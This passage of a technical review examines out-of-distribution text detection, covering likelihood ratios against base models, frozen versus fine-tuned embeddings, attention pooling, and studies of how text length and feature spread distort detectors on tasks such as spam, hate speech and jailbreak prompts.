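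In a twelve-token sentence from the soup recipe, eight tokens might be words like "the" and "until" that both models predict equally well, so they add nothing to the log ratio, whatever their probability. The other four, such as "simmer", might each have a probability of 1/512 under the newspaper's model and 1/64 under the background model. Each adds $\log(1/8)$, for a total of about −8.3. Nobody has to decide beforehand which tokens are background, because the subtraction is done token by token.

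"Semantic" has a broader meaning here than in Arora and colleagues' account, where it covers only features that correlate with the label. A newspaper's house style, for example, may be unrelated to whether an article is about politics or sport, but it still affects the ratio if the model trained on the newspaper has learned it and the background model has not.

### Results on images and bacterial DNA

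Ren, Liu and colleagues built a background model by training a second model of the same design on corrupted training data. They replaced randomly chosen values in each input, usually 10% to 20% of them. This noise destroys specific patterns but leaves the overall statistics largely intact.

On images, the correction raised AUROC from 0.089 to 0.994 when pictures of clothing were the reference and handwritten digits were OOD. The raw likelihood had mostly followed the share of black pixels in each picture, with a correlation of 0.85. With CIFAR-10 as the reference and house numbers as OOD, AUROC rose from 0.095 to about 0.93.

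The DNA experiment is closer to text, since a genome is a sequence of letters. The reference set contained ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011, and the OOD set contained sixty classes discovered after 2016. Every sequence had 250 letters, so length could not affect the results. Raw likelihood depended heavily on the share of the letters G and C, which varies widely among bacteria. The likelihood ratio was roughly independent of that share, but it raised AUROC only from 0.626 to 0.755. Even with the misleading signal removed, about a quarter of random pairs of one known and one new sequence were ranked in the wrong order.

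The method also needs some OOD data to set the amount of noise, although neither model trains on it. Ren, Liu and colleagues chose the amount by testing on OOD sets other than those in the final evaluation, and report that artificial OOD data can be used instead.

### A fine-tuned language model compared with its base

Zhang and colleagues avoid building a background model. An organisation that has fine-tuned a language model usually still has access to the pretrained version, called the base, so they use that:

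$$A_{\text{LR}}(x) = \log p_{\text{base}}(x) - \log p_{\text{tuned}}(x)$$

The sign is the reverse of Ren, Liu and colleagues', so high values indicate an unfamiliar text. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, supports this form because no test catches more OOD inputs at a given rate of false alarms than one based on the ratio of the true OOD probability to the true ID probability. But nobody knows the OOD probability, as Li and colleagues' criticism of density models showed. Zhang and colleagues use the base model's probability instead, assuming that unfamiliar texts will at least be ordinary human language.

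They tested the ratio on four far-OOD and near-OOD references and four spam collections. For spam they fine-tuned on legitimate messages only. These are the AUROCs for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2:

| Reference | OOD texts | Raw likelihood | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | SST-2 sentences | 0.008 | 1.000 |
| 20 Newsgroups | IMDB reviews | 0.755 | 1.000 |
| ROSTD, requests to a digital assistant | Requests outside its tasks | 0.960 | 0.994 |
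| SNIPS, five kinds of voice command | Weather and restaurant requests | 0.912 | 0.993 |
| CLINC150, 150 kinds of request | Requests of no known kind | 0.821 | 0.917 |
| Enron company email | Spam | 0.721 | 0.991 |
| Ling-Spam, a linguistics mailing list | Spam | 0.552 | 0.967 |
| SpamAssassin email | Spam | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| SMS messages | Spam | 0.960 | 0.866 |

The first row is weak evidence for the ratio, although it looks the most impressive. Zhang and colleagues compare the ratio with raw likelihood, not with perplexity, so the jump from 0.008 combines the effect of correcting for length with any other effects of the ratio. They also define raw likelihood with the symbol they use for the base model. If they meant this literally, the baseline contains no information about the reference, and part of the gain comes from fine-tuning.

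The rows for digital assistants are more informative because the two sets come from similar settings. On SNIPS, the ratio removed most of the remaining errors. Vocabulary could still explain much of this improvement, since weather requests tend to contain words that the other five kinds of command do not. On CLINC150, the ratio performed worse than a Mahalanobis method, which used the 150 labels and reached 0.982.

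### Spam with deliberate misspellings

On SMS spam, the likelihood ratio made detection worse. FPR95 rose from 8.8% to 48.7%, and with the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 it reached 76.1%. On SpamAssassin, AUROC hardly changed, but FPR95 rose from 9.6% to 29.6%.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the SMS result to spammers who misspell words to get past filters, which breaks the assumption that OOD texts are ordinary language. A garbled fragment with a probability of 1/20,000 under both models adds 9.9 nats to the surprise measured by raw likelihood. It adds nothing to the log ratio, because the two equal terms cancel when one is subtracted from the other. The many header fields in SpamAssassin messages are also unlike ordinary prose.

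The explanation is plausible, but message length could also explain the result. Advertisers have reason to fill a text message, while friends often send a few words. An unaveraged likelihood would flag the longer messages regardless of spelling, in which case the 0.960 for raw likelihood would partly reflect a shortcut. Correcting the spelling in the spam, or comparing messages of equal length, would help separate the two explanations.

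When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the base model on spam and used the result in the numerator, the AUROC on SMS rose to 1.000. This suggests that the choice of background model caused the failure. But fine-tuning also turns the method into a supervised spam classifier, and naive Bayes, a far simpler classifier, reached 0.988 when it was also given examples of spam.

### What the ratio leaves uncorrected

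Length does not cancel completely. The log ratio is a sum over tokens, so a small difference per token grows with the text. Suppose fine-tuning makes each token of a news article 0.5 nats more probable. A 40-token article then scores −20 and a 10-token news brief scores −5, where lower scores mean more familiar text. An unfamiliar text of 100 tokens that gains only 0.1 nats per token scores −10, so it looks more familiar than the brief. Dividing by the number of tokens would put them in the right order. With 20 Newsgroups as the reference, this effect probably helps the ratio, because the reference posts are long and most of the OOD texts are short. The perfect score on IMDB is harder to explain by length.

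Repetition should largely cancel in the ratio, since both models assign high probability to a repeated phrase. That would stop repetitive texts from looking especially familiar, but repetition itself would not cause the detector to flag them.

Fine-tuning can also fail to produce a good model of the reference. Zhang and colleagues tested MetaMath, a version of Llama 2 tuned to solve maths problems, with questions from a maths test as the reference and general yes/no questions as OOD. Applied to the questions alone, the ratio had an AUROC of 0.130. They attribute this to short, uninformative questions, but a lack of information should give an AUROC near 0.5, not far below it. If the tuning rewarded only correct answers, it may have made MetaMath a worse model of the questions.

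Their remedy was to score the tuned model's answer to each question, because MetaMath tends to respond to non-mathematical questions with needless calculation. The ratio reached 0.614 for the answer alone and 0.751 for the answer given the question. With a model tuned on law, the order reversed on the same yes/no questions, with 0.888 for the answer alone and 0.131 for the answer given the question. An operator would need OOD examples to know which ratio to use.

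Larger models have not clearly solved these problems. Zhang and colleagues argue that the ratio improves with scale, because an earlier study found it worse than another method when both models were versions of the small GPT-2. But between 7 and 13 billion parameters, the AUROC was flat on CLINC150 and fell on all the spam collections except Enron. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes the ratio as effective at separating ID from OOD samples. That claim is broader than the spam and question results support.

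*Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) concerns a different task, telling machine-written from human text. It reports that a score based on absolute likelihood wrongly flags formal human writing. Dividing by the likelihood under a GPT-2 model tuned on a broad collection of human texts raised the AUROC against New York Times articles from 0.838 to 0.992. The 0.992 figure uses the best-performing weight for the correction, so it may be optimistic. The correction also made the detector worse at recognising text from different generators.

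The comparison does not have to include a fine-tuned model either. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) names Zhang and colleagues' setting as the closest to its own, but replaces the fine-tuned model with a small auxiliary model that scores how the language model's internal activations change from layer to layer.

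## Near-perfect scores from pretrained embeddings

A likelihood ratio needs a language model fine-tuned on the reference texts. In 2023, Uppaal and colleagues asked whether a detector needs fine-tuning at all. They used the pretrained RoBERTa, without changing its weights, to embed the texts, and tried two scores for how far each new text lay from the reference texts. Several pairs of datasets were separated with results that were perfect to three decimal places. On headlines about unseen topics, however, one of the two scores did little better than chance.

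### Frozen and fine-tuned embeddings compared

RoBERTa computes a vector for every token, and Uppaal and colleagues use the one for the special token that opens each text. Averaging all the token vectors gave almost identical results. They embed the reference texts once, then score a new text by Mahalanobis or kNN distance. The best value of $k$ was 1, so the kNN score is the distance to the most similar reference text. They call the method zero-shot because it doesn't update the model's weights, but it still needs the reference texts, and the Mahalanobis score also needs their labels.

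For comparison, they fine-tuned RoBERTa for ten epochs, or passes through the training data. One version had ordinary classifier training, and another continued RoBERTa's pretraining on the reference texts before that. A further version used supervised contrastive learning, which pulls the embeddings of texts with the same label together and pushes the others apart. These are the AUROCs for the frozen model and the contrastive version:

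| Reference | OOD texts | kNN, frozen | kNN, fine-tuned | Mahalanobis, frozen | Mahalanobis, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | SST-2 sentences | 1.000 | 0.969 | 1.000 | 0.980 |
| 20 Newsgroups | RTE passages | 1.000 | 0.923 | 1.000 | 0.952 |
| 20 Newsgroups | IMDB reviews | 0.988 | 0.958 | 0.990 | 0.970 |
| IMDB reviews | SST-2 sentences | 0.967 | 0.838 | 0.996 | 0.865 |
| HuffPost headlines | HuffPost headlines on other topics | 0.816 | 0.925 | 0.550 | 0.877 |

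(The main results give ordinary classifier training the same two values on the headlines. That looks like a copying error, because the epoch-by-epoch results have 0.924 and 0.887.)

At a threshold that accepts 95% of newsgroup posts, the frozen model accepted no SST-2 sentences or RTE passages, while the best fine-tuned model accepted 24.8% of the RTE passages. The fine-tuned model did better on the headlines, where it accepted 46.7% of those on unseen topics. The frozen model's Mahalanobis score accepted 93.9% of them, which is close to chance.

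The fine-tuned results come from single training runs. Uppaal and colleagues also report averages over three runs for two of the pairs, but these match the single runs to three decimal places for every model, which is surprising for separately trained networks. Colombo, Gomes and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection*, criticise comparisons based on one trained model, because detection results vary with the random seed and with when training stops. This variation doesn't affect the frozen results, and the gap on the headlines is probably too large for it to matter.

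### Domain clusters and the effect of fine-tuning

Uppaal and colleagues attribute these results to *domain clusters*. When they plotted the frozen embeddings in two dimensions, the newsgroup posts, RTE passages and SST-2 sentences each formed a separate cluster. A text from another dataset therefore lies far from all the reference texts. Headlines on known and unseen topics come from the same domain, so their embeddings overlap and distance is of little use for telling them apart.

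They also measured angles between embeddings. In the frozen model, the mean embeddings of two newsgroups were on average only 1.5 degrees apart, and one epoch of classifier training increased this to 91 degrees. The 1.5-degree angle is weaker evidence for a domain cluster than it looks, because RoBERTa's embeddings seem to point in much the same direction whatever the text. *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Liu, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) used a larger version of RoBERTa and found an average cosine similarity of 0.9991, or about 2.4 degrees, between requests in CLINC150, which are of 150 different kinds. The gap between datasets is better evidence for domain clusters.

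Classifier training pushes the known classes apart. According to Uppaal and colleagues, the fine-tuned model then treats an RTE passage as if it belonged to one of the newsgroups, so the passage ends up between the class clusters it most resembles and is no longer far from every cluster.

To lower the Mahalanobis scores, fine-tuning must reduce the gap between domains more than it reduces the variation among reference texts, at least in the directions that separated the datasets. Shrinking both equally would leave the scores unchanged, because the covariance matrix corrects for scale. Suppose newsgroup posts vary along some direction with a standard deviation of 1, and an RTE passage lies 8 units from their mean. That direction adds $8^2/1^2 = 64$ to the squared distance. If fine-tuning shrinks both the gap and the standard deviation to an eighth, the contribution is still $1^2/(1/8)^2 =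 64$. If the gap shrinks to 1 but the standard deviation only shrinks to 1/2, the contribution falls to 4.

Detection gets worse as training continues. With IMDB as the reference and SST-2 as OOD, ordinary classifier training lowered the Mahalanobis AUROC from 0.996 to 0.951 after one epoch and 0.893 after ten. The last nine epochs barely improved the classifier, whose accuracy on the reviews rose from 93.8% to 93.9%. With 20 Newsgroups, choosing when to stop is harder because longer training improved the classifier more. Between one epoch and ten, accuracy rose from 79.1% to 85.8%, while the AUROC against RTE fell from 0.961 to 0.945. Uppaal and colleagues suggest stopping early as a compromise.

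They also trained only a classifier on top of a frozen RoBERTa, but its accuracy on the newsgroups was just 61% after 100 epochs. An operator could instead run a fine-tuned classifier and a separate frozen detector. With this setup, the newspaper from the earlier examples would catch texts from very different sources without making its classifier worse, but the newspaper would still need the fine-tuned embeddings to catch articles on unfamiliar topics.

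### What a domain cluster may encode

"Domain" can mean topic, source, format or length, and most of the dataset pairs differ in all four. Two pairs help to distinguish their effects. IMDB and SST-2 share a subject and a task, but IMDB contains whole reviews and SST-2 contains single sentences. The frozen Mahalanobis score separates them almost perfectly, at 0.996. The HuffPost headlines share a source and a format but differ in topic, and the same score gets only 0.550 on them. A detector that relied mainly on topic should do better on the HuffPost headlines than on IMDB and SST-2.

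Frozen embeddings can still contain information about topic. Nearest-neighbour distance reached 0.816 on the headlines, perhaps because a headline on an unseen topic can lack close neighbours even when it is no further than usual from the overall mean. HuffPost topics also overlap, so a fairer test would be the forum posts that Baran and colleagues divided into computing, politics and sport, which share a format but cover subjects that are further apart.

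The newsgroup pairs contain many other cues. The reference posts are Usenet messages, which usually have header lines, quoted replies and signatures, and Uppaal and colleagues don't mention removing these when they describe their data preparation. The posts are also long, whereas most of the OOD sets contain short texts, such as single sentences, image captions, headlines or requests to a digital assistant. If 99% of the posts are longer than every caption, a detector that only counts words will have an AUROC of at least 0.99.

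The frozen model scored 1.000 on every OOD set tested against 20 Newsgroups except IMDB, the only set of long texts. This would be expected if length helped the model detect the shorter texts. But length can't explain much of the 0.990 it still reached on IMDB, because the experiments cut every text at 256 tokens. IMDB reviews average 231 words, which is usually more than 256 tokens, so many of the reviews and newsgroup posts must have been the same length when they entered the model.

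A feature can also separate two datasets without affecting the score. *Detecting out-of-distribution text using topological features of transformer-based language models* (Pollano, Chaudhuri and Simmons, 2023) used HuffPost headlines with their abstracts as the reference and IMDB reviews as OOD. The reviews are so much longer that a word count would probably separate the two sets very well. Yet frozen embeddings from BERT, a close relative of RoBERTa, had an AUROC of only 0.680 with nearest-neighbour distance and 0.799 with Mahalanobis distance. BERT's developers warn that the vector for its opening token is not a meaningful summary of a text before fine-tuning, so the weakness may be specific to BERT. Still, RoBERTa's near-perfect results don't extend to every pretrained encoder. Fine-tuning improved the two scores to 0.771 and 0.814, even though the texts came from different domains.

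Pollano and colleagues did much better, with an AUROC of 0.940, when they scored texts by the structure of BERT's attention maps, which contain a weight for every pair of tokens. This method may be sensitive to length because one of its features is an entropy that can't exceed $\log_2(n-1)$ for a text of $n$ tokens. In their example, an eight-word headline that becomes ten tokens with two special ones, the limit is about 3.17 and the measured entropy is 3.108. For 200 tokens, the limit is about 7.6.

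To find out which features affect a score, one has to change each separately. Removing the headers from the newsgroup posts and scoring the posts again would show whether headers matter, and comparing texts of matched length would show whether length does. A bag-of-words oracle can only show that vocabulary would have been enough to detect the out-of-distribution texts.

### Larger language models

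Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison with LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. They used the embedding of the last token, because LLaMA processes text from left to right and only that vector depends on the whole text. Across model sizes, the frozen models had Mahalanobis AUROCs between 0.995 and 1 with 20 Newsgroups as the reference, and between 0.991 and 0.994 with SST-2.

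They also tested a larger frozen RoBERTa. Its AUROC was 0.998 with 20 Newsgroups as the reference but 0.971 with SST-2, where it accepted 15.2% of the OOD texts. So RoBERTa's near-perfect results depended partly on the choice of reference. SST-2 sentences are short, like the questions and captions among the OOD texts, so length is a less useful cue and it is harder to attribute LLaMA's 0.991 to it. However, Liu and colleagues left IMDB out of the SST-2 tests because both are sentiment datasets, which removed the one OOD set with the same subject as the reference.

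Their harder test took requests about a single subject from CLINC150, banking or travel, and used half of the request types as the reference and the other half as OOD. These are the Mahalanobis AUROCs of the frozen models:

| LLaMA parameters | Banking | Travel |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 0.896 | 0.895 |
| 13 billion | 0.905 | 0.942 |
| 30 billion | 0.895 | 0.926 |
| 65 billion | 0.951 | 0.959 |

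Liu and colleagues conclude that detection of such near-OOD texts improves with scale. On banking, all of the improvement comes with the largest model, which is weak evidence for a trend. Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter model helped just as much, raising its score on banking to 0.958.

A fine-tuned RoBERTa scored only 0.821 on the banking requests. When questions about an account balance were among the known types, it mistook most questions about bills, such as "what are my bills this month", for balance questions. LLaMA got most of these right but failed on "what is the balance on my bills". Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to the narrow range of directions in RoBERTa's embeddings. The average cosine similarity between banking requests was 0.9992 for RoBERTa and 0.5529 for LLaMA. This is a good reason for cosine distance to work better with LLaMA, but a less convincing one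 for Mahalanobis distance, which removes most of the effect of a shared direction by subtracting the mean and rescaling the rest. LLaMA is also a far larger model, which might explain some of the difference.

Whether fine-tuning makes distance scores worse seems to depend on how the model is fine-tuned. Adding a classifier to LLaMA and training it on SST-2 made the scores worse as training continued, as with RoBERTa, but training LLaMA to generate the name of the label left them fairly stable. In Liu and colleagues' plots, generative training also formed separate clusters for the classes, but the OOD texts stayed outside them.

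When they fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model with one post from each newsgroup and used the same number of posts as the reference, cosine distance still had an AUROC of 0.991. Twenty posts can't cover everything people discuss in twenty newsgroups, so the score more likely depended on coarse properties that nearly all the posts share and the other datasets lack. On the banking requests, one example per type of request gave an AUROC of 0.905.

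### Pooling the tokens of a text

All these methods reduce a text to one vector before they compare it with the reference. Ren and colleagues averaged the token embeddings, which can hide what makes a text unusual. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which each text has two tokens and each token's embedding has two numbers. Every reference text has one token near $(1,1)$ and one near $(-1,-1)$, while every OOD text has one near $(-1,1)$ and one near $(1,-1)$. Both kinds of text average to about $(0,0)$, so no distance between averages can separate them.

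Their method, AP-OOD, replaces the plain average with attention pooling. It learns a set of vectors $w_1,\dots,w_M$ and uses each one to weight the tokens. If the columns of $Z$ are a text's token embeddings, the pooled value for $w_j$ is

$$s_j(Z) = w_j^{\top} Z\,\mathrm{softmax}(\beta Z^{\top} w_j)$$

The softmax turns the match between each token and $w_j$ into weights that add up to one, and $\beta$ controls how strongly they favour the best matches. AP-OOD computes the same quantity for all the reference tokens joined together, $\tilde Z$, and adds up the squared differences:

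$$d^2(Z) = \sum_{j=1}^{M}\left(s_j(Z) - s_j(\tilde Z)\right)^2$$

Let $w = (1,1)$ and $\beta = 1$ in the two-token example. The tokens of a reference text have matches of 2 and −2 with $w$, so the softmax gives them weights of 0.982 and 0.018, and the pooled value is about 1.93. Both tokens of an OOD text have a match of 0, so its pooled value is 0. The squared difference from the reference is about 3.7 for the OOD text and 0 for the reference text. With $\beta = 0$, all tokens get equal weight, so both pooled values are 0 and the texts are again indistinguishable. Hofmann and colleagues prove that when $\beta = 0$, their distance is the Mahalanobis distance between averages if there are as many vectors as embedding dimensions and the texts have equal length.

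Training reduces the distances of reference texts, while a penalty stops the vectors $w_j$ from shrinking to zero. Training needs no OOD texts, but Hofmann and colleagues chose settings such as $\beta$ by how well the detector separated reference texts from general web text.

The tests of AP-OOD used the summarisation and translation pairs of Ren and colleagues, except for one set of forum threads that its publishers had retracted. With BBC articles as the reference and CNN and Daily Mail articles as OOD, the AUROC on the input rose from 0.690 with Mahalanobis distance to 0.975 with AP-OOD, and the share of OOD articles accepted as in-distribution fell from 92.2% to 12.9%. Both methods had an AUROC of 0.998 on chat dialogues, so most of the gain was on the pairs that averaging handled badly.

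A method that weights individual tokens could reach 0.975 by finding a publisher's name or a standard phrase at the start of each article. Hofmann and colleagues looked at the attention weights for one generated summary from each of the four OOD sets and found it hard to trace the score to a few tokens. This is only weak evidence against that explanation, because four summaries are a small sample and the 0.975 is for the articles rather than the summaries.

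In another experiment, the reference was the Pile, a very broad text collection used to train the language model Pythia. Mahalanobis distance averaged only 0.678 over five OOD sets, while AP-OOD averaged 0.867. On posts from the forum 4chan, Mahalanobis distance scored 0.353, which means it ranked them as more familiar than the reference. These low scores fit the idea of domain clusters, because a reference that mixes many sources does not form a single compact cloud.

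Out-of-distribution texts remained difficult to detect in translation. AP-OOD reached an AUROC of 0.632 on the input for legal texts, which none of Ren and colleagues' scores detected. Hofmann and colleagues then trained AP-OOD with 100,000 examples of web text as outliers. This raised the AUROC on a set of news texts from 0.564 to 0.899, but the AUROC on legal texts was 0.603, no better than before. They name the choice of outliers as a limitation, since the detector may learn a boundary that doesn't suit the texts it later receives.

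They also doubt how far results on specific datasets indicate a general ability to detect OOD texts, because most plausible inputs remain untested. Their own results without outliers depend heavily on the dataset. For the same detector with the same reference, they report an AUROC of 0.956 on computing texts and 0.564 on the news texts.

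## What remains after texts are matched by length

In a common collection of SMS texts, ordinary messages average 21 tokens and spam messages average 51. A detector that measured only length would catch much of the spam, which strengthens the suspicion that length helped Zhang and colleagues' raw likelihood score. In *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, Saghir (2026) tested how much of a detector's performance remains when normal and unfamiliar texts are about equally long. Saghir posted the preprint in April 2026 and heavily revised it in October, and the two versions conflict on some important points.

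Most of the tests use four tasks. The average lengths are from the April version:

| Task | ID texts | OOD texts | Tokens, ID | Tokens, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Ordinary SMS messages | SMS spam | 21 | 51 |
| Jailbreak | Ordinary prompts | Prompts meant to get round a chatbot's rules | 103 | 331 |
| ToxicChat | Non-toxic messages to a chatbot | Toxic messages | 32 | 83 |
| HateSpeech | Ordinary tweets | Tweets labelled as hate speech | 27 | 28 |

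### How length can enter a score

Many of the detectors that Saghir examined use a language model's internal states. Each layer of the model computes a vector for every token, and attention weights determine how much that vector draws on each token up to that point. The weights for one token add up to one. Some detectors use entropy to measure how evenly the model spreads this attention. Over $T$ tokens, the entropy is at most $\log T$, which it reaches when every weight is $1/T$.

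The first token of a text can attend only to itself, the second to two tokens, and so on. The largest possible average over the whole text is therefore

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log t \;=\; \frac{\log T!}{T}\;\approx\;\log T-1$$

If the model spread its attention evenly, a 51-token message would score higher than a 21-token one (2.99 nats against 2.16), whatever their content. The attention-map features of Pollano and colleagues have a similar limit.

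In practice, attention entropy tends to rise with text length, although a higher maximum doesn't force it to. The April version reports correlations between the two of 0.84 to 0.91 across the four tasks. The correlations were lower for a normalised entropy, between 0.15 and 0.69. Length becomes a shortcut only if the score varies with length and the two groups of texts also differ in length. On HateSpeech, the correlation for unnormalised entropy was 0.84, but length can hardly have affected detection because hateful and ordinary tweets are almost equally long.

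Saghir also tried to prove that some features, such as averages over all the token vectors in a layer, are largely safe from this problem. If $B$ limits the size of the vectors and $K$ limits how quickly a feature can change with them, then adding one token to a message of $T$ tokens can change the feature by at most $4KB/(T+1)$. This bound is correct but guarantees little. Over the thirty-token difference between an average ordinary message and an average spam message, it permits a total change of about $3.5KB$, and the feature can't vary by more than $4KB$ in any case. Saghir concedes in the April version that the practical claim rests on measurement. The combined score had a correlation of only 0.22 with length.

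### Comparing texts of similar length

Length matching sorts all the texts into bins by length and draws equal numbers of ID and OOD texts from each bin. The April version uses ten bins. Three are enough for an example with 100 ordinary messages and 100 spam messages:

| Length in tokens | Ordinary | Spam | Kept from each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 25 | 70 | 10 | 10 |
| 26 to 45 | 20 | 30 | 20 |
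| Over 45 | 10 | 60 | 10 |

A detector that uses only a message's length bin has an AUROC of 0.845 on all 200 messages. On the 80 that remain after matching, both groups have the same distribution over the bins, so the detector's AUROC is exactly 0.5.

Texts within one bin can still differ in length, so it helps to check how well length alone separates the matched groups. *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* (2026) does this after matching false and correct answers by length, where the answers come from models that use retrieved documents. Across eight combinations of model and dataset, length alone had an AUROC between 0.500 and 0.530. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) instead evaluates scores separately within five length groups, and warns that such groups retain some variation in length and don't isolate its causal effect.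 One dataset could not be grouped this way because 99.45% of one model's valid responses had reached the 256-token limit.

The largest drop that Saghir reports is for Input-D2H. The original score, from *D2HScore* (2025), was designed to detect false statements in a model's answers. It is the average of two normalised quantities, dispersion (how much the representations vary within a layer) and drift (how much they change from layer to layer). Saghir applied it to incoming texts instead:

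| Score | Task | AUROC, all texts | AUROC, matched by length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input-D2H | Spam | 0.919 | 0.530 |
| Input-D2H | Jailbreak | 0.836 | 0.455 |
| CED-1C | Spam | 0.890 | 0.828 |

On Spam, for which Saghir used development data, Input-D2H drops from excellent to little better than chance. On Jailbreak, it performs slightly below chance.

CED-1C, which uses differences between embeddings at different layers, kept most of its performance on the same task. This result is hard to reconcile with the April version, which claimed that several attention-based scores, including CED, fall to chance once length is matched. That version also reported a correlation of 0.97 between CED and length on Spam. The two versions may compute the score differently. If they don't, a score can correlate strongly with length and still contain other information that separates spam from ordinary messages.

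Matching improved the results on some tasks for a third score, Input-TV, which measures how much a text's representation fluctuates between layers. This can happen, for example, when a score falls as texts get longer and the OOD texts are the longer ones. Their length then makes them look in-distribution, and matching removes that effect.

In the April version, matching texts by length lowered the AUROC of a nearest-neighbour distance at the model's input layer from 0.759 to 0.389 on Jailbreak. The same kind of distance at the last layer had an AUROC of 0.684 after matching, so the model's processing seems to add information that the input vectors lack. The April version also reports that the AUROC for the confidence scores of WildGuard, a published safety filter, fell from 0.80 to 0.54. Saghir notes that this drop concerns the ranking of texts by confidence, not the accuracy of the filter's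 verdicts.

Matching kept only 30% of the Spam texts. Those that remain are unusual for their groups, because most of the discarded texts are short ordinary messages and long spam. A score that fails on short spam might still recognise typical spam by something other than length, such as the number of separate offers in a message. Matching can't rule this out, because it selects texts without changing them. Isolating the effect of length would require lengthening or shortening the same message while keeping everything else the same. Saghir did something similar in the April version by cutting ordinary texts to between 32 and 512 tokens. Two features based on the share of attention in each layer's output then had correlations of 0.63 and 0.71 with length. But this experiment measured features of ID texts only, so it doesn't show how detection would change.

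The unmatched AUROC is the relevant one for an operator who only wants to keep spam out, at least until spammers start writing shorter messages. To support a claim that the detector responds to content, or to how the model processes it, the matched AUROC matters.

### Useful features with a reversed ranking

Length can't explain the results on HateSpeech, where hateful and ordinary tweets were almost equally long before matching. Saghir described each tweet by trajectory features, which measure how its representation changes from layer to layer, such as the cosine similarity between the vectors of consecutive layers. A linear classifier trained on labelled examples of both groups separated held-out tweets with an AUROC of 0.644. A distance score using the same features but fitted only to ordinary tweets had an AUROC of 0.444. The features therefore contain information about hate speech, but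 the distance score tends to rank hateful tweets as more familiar than ordinary ones. ToxicChat shows the same contrast.

The reason lies in what a distance measures. Let $\mu$ be the mean of the ID features, and let $x$ come from a group with mean $m$ and covariance $S$. Write $x-\mu$ as $(x-m)+(m-\mu)$ and take the average of its squared length. The cross term vanishes, because $x-m$ averages to zero, which leaves

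$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x-\mu\rVert^2 \;=\; \lVert m-\mu\rVert^2 \;+\; \mathrm{tr}(S)$$

The first term measures how far the group's centre is from the reference, and the second, the sum of the variances, measures the group's spread. For the ID texts, the first term is zero. An OOD group whose centre is well away from the reference can therefore still be closer to it on average than the ID texts are, if its members vary less. The same holds for Mahalanobis distance after the features are rescaled by the ID covariance.

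One feature is enough to illustrate this. Suppose the ID values have mean 0 and variance 1, and the OOD values have mean 0.5 and variance 0.25. The mean squared distance from the ID centre is then

$$\text{ID: } 0^2+1=1 \qquad\qquad \text{OOD: } 0.5^2+0.25=0.5$$

ID values are often far from zero on both sides, while OOD values are mostly between 0 and 1. The distance score treats 2 and −2 alike, so it often ranks ID texts as more anomalous than OOD texts. If both groups follow bell curves, its AUROC is about 0.41. Using the feature's value itself as the score, with higher values counted as more anomalous, gives 0.67. A linear classifier can learn from labels that OOD values tend to be higher.

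Saghir found this pattern in the reversed tasks, where the OOD groups had more distant centres but a tighter spread. That fits the formula, although averages don't fully determine a ranking. For example, if ten ID texts each have a squared distance of 1, nine OOD texts each have 0.5 and one OOD text has 20, the OOD average is higher (2.45 versus 1), but the AUROC is only 0.1.

To test whether spread affects the ranking, Saghir changed the spread of the OOD features while keeping their centre fixed. In the one-feature example, doubling each OOD value's deviation from 0.5 raises the variance to 1, the mean squared distance to 1.25, and the AUROC from about 0.41 to 0.54. In Saghir's experiment, equalising the spread improved results on some tasks and worsened them on others. It should worsen them where the OOD texts vary more than the ID texts, because the wider spread helps the detector identify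 OOD texts. The experiment supports the claim that spread influences the ranking, but the adjustment can't be used to repair a detector because it requires labels showing which texts are OOD. It also changes feature values directly, possibly to values that no text would produce.

Two further tests used settings that Saghir had fixed beforehand. The distance score had an AUROC of 0.467 on Civil Comments, a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity, and 0.435 on ironic tweets from the benchmark TweetEval. The irony result extends the finding beyond toxic language, but both values are close to chance. With $n$ texts in each group, the AUROC of an uninformative score has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{6n}$. Two standard errors below 0.5 is therefore 0.435 with about 160 texts per group and 0.467 with about 600.

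Another group of tests produced no more reversals. Distance scores also ranked OOD texts correctly in most of the experiments by Uppaal and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues, so reversal is possible but not typical. It can still be severe. In the April version, Saghir scored the Jailbreak prompts with seven general-purpose embedding models, and all seven had AUROCs below 0.5, with a low of 0.10.

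These values appear to come from texts that were not matched by length, and the jailbreak prompts were about three times as long as the ordinary ones. Length could cause such a reversal because an average over many token vectors usually varies less than an average over few, so the embeddings of long texts may cluster more tightly. Jailbreak prompts also tend to reuse the same instructions, which would make them resemble one another at any length.

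Reversing the sign of the distance would raise the HateSpeech result to only 0.556, well below the labelled classifier's 0.644. As with perplexity on the challenge sets, reversing the sign would also lower the score on tasks where the distance already ranks texts in the right order.

### What changed between the two versions

The April version presented what it called a two-pathway framework, in which OOD texts with distinctive vocabulary stand out in ordinary embeddings, while manipulative prompts in familiar words stand out only in how the model processes them. Saghir linked this difference to two components of each layer. Attention, which moves information between tokens, was supposed to matter more for jailbreaks, while the MLP blocks, which transform each token's vector separately, were supposed to matter more for hate speech.

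Saghir tested this by activation patching, replacing one component's output on an OOD text with its output on an ID text, for 200 pairs of texts per task. Replacing attention had 1.61 times as much effect as replacing the MLP blocks on Jailbreak, and 0.78 times as much on HateSpeech. The differences on Spam and ToxicChat were not statistically significant. A separate analysis compared how much each component differed between ID and OOD texts in each layer. On HateSpeech, attention differed more in 68% of the layers of Qwen3-0.6B, the main model, but in only 18.8% of the layers of Llama-3.2-1B. These results gave little support to a general account of how models process unfamiliar text, and the title and abstract of the October version no longer mention pathways or circuits.

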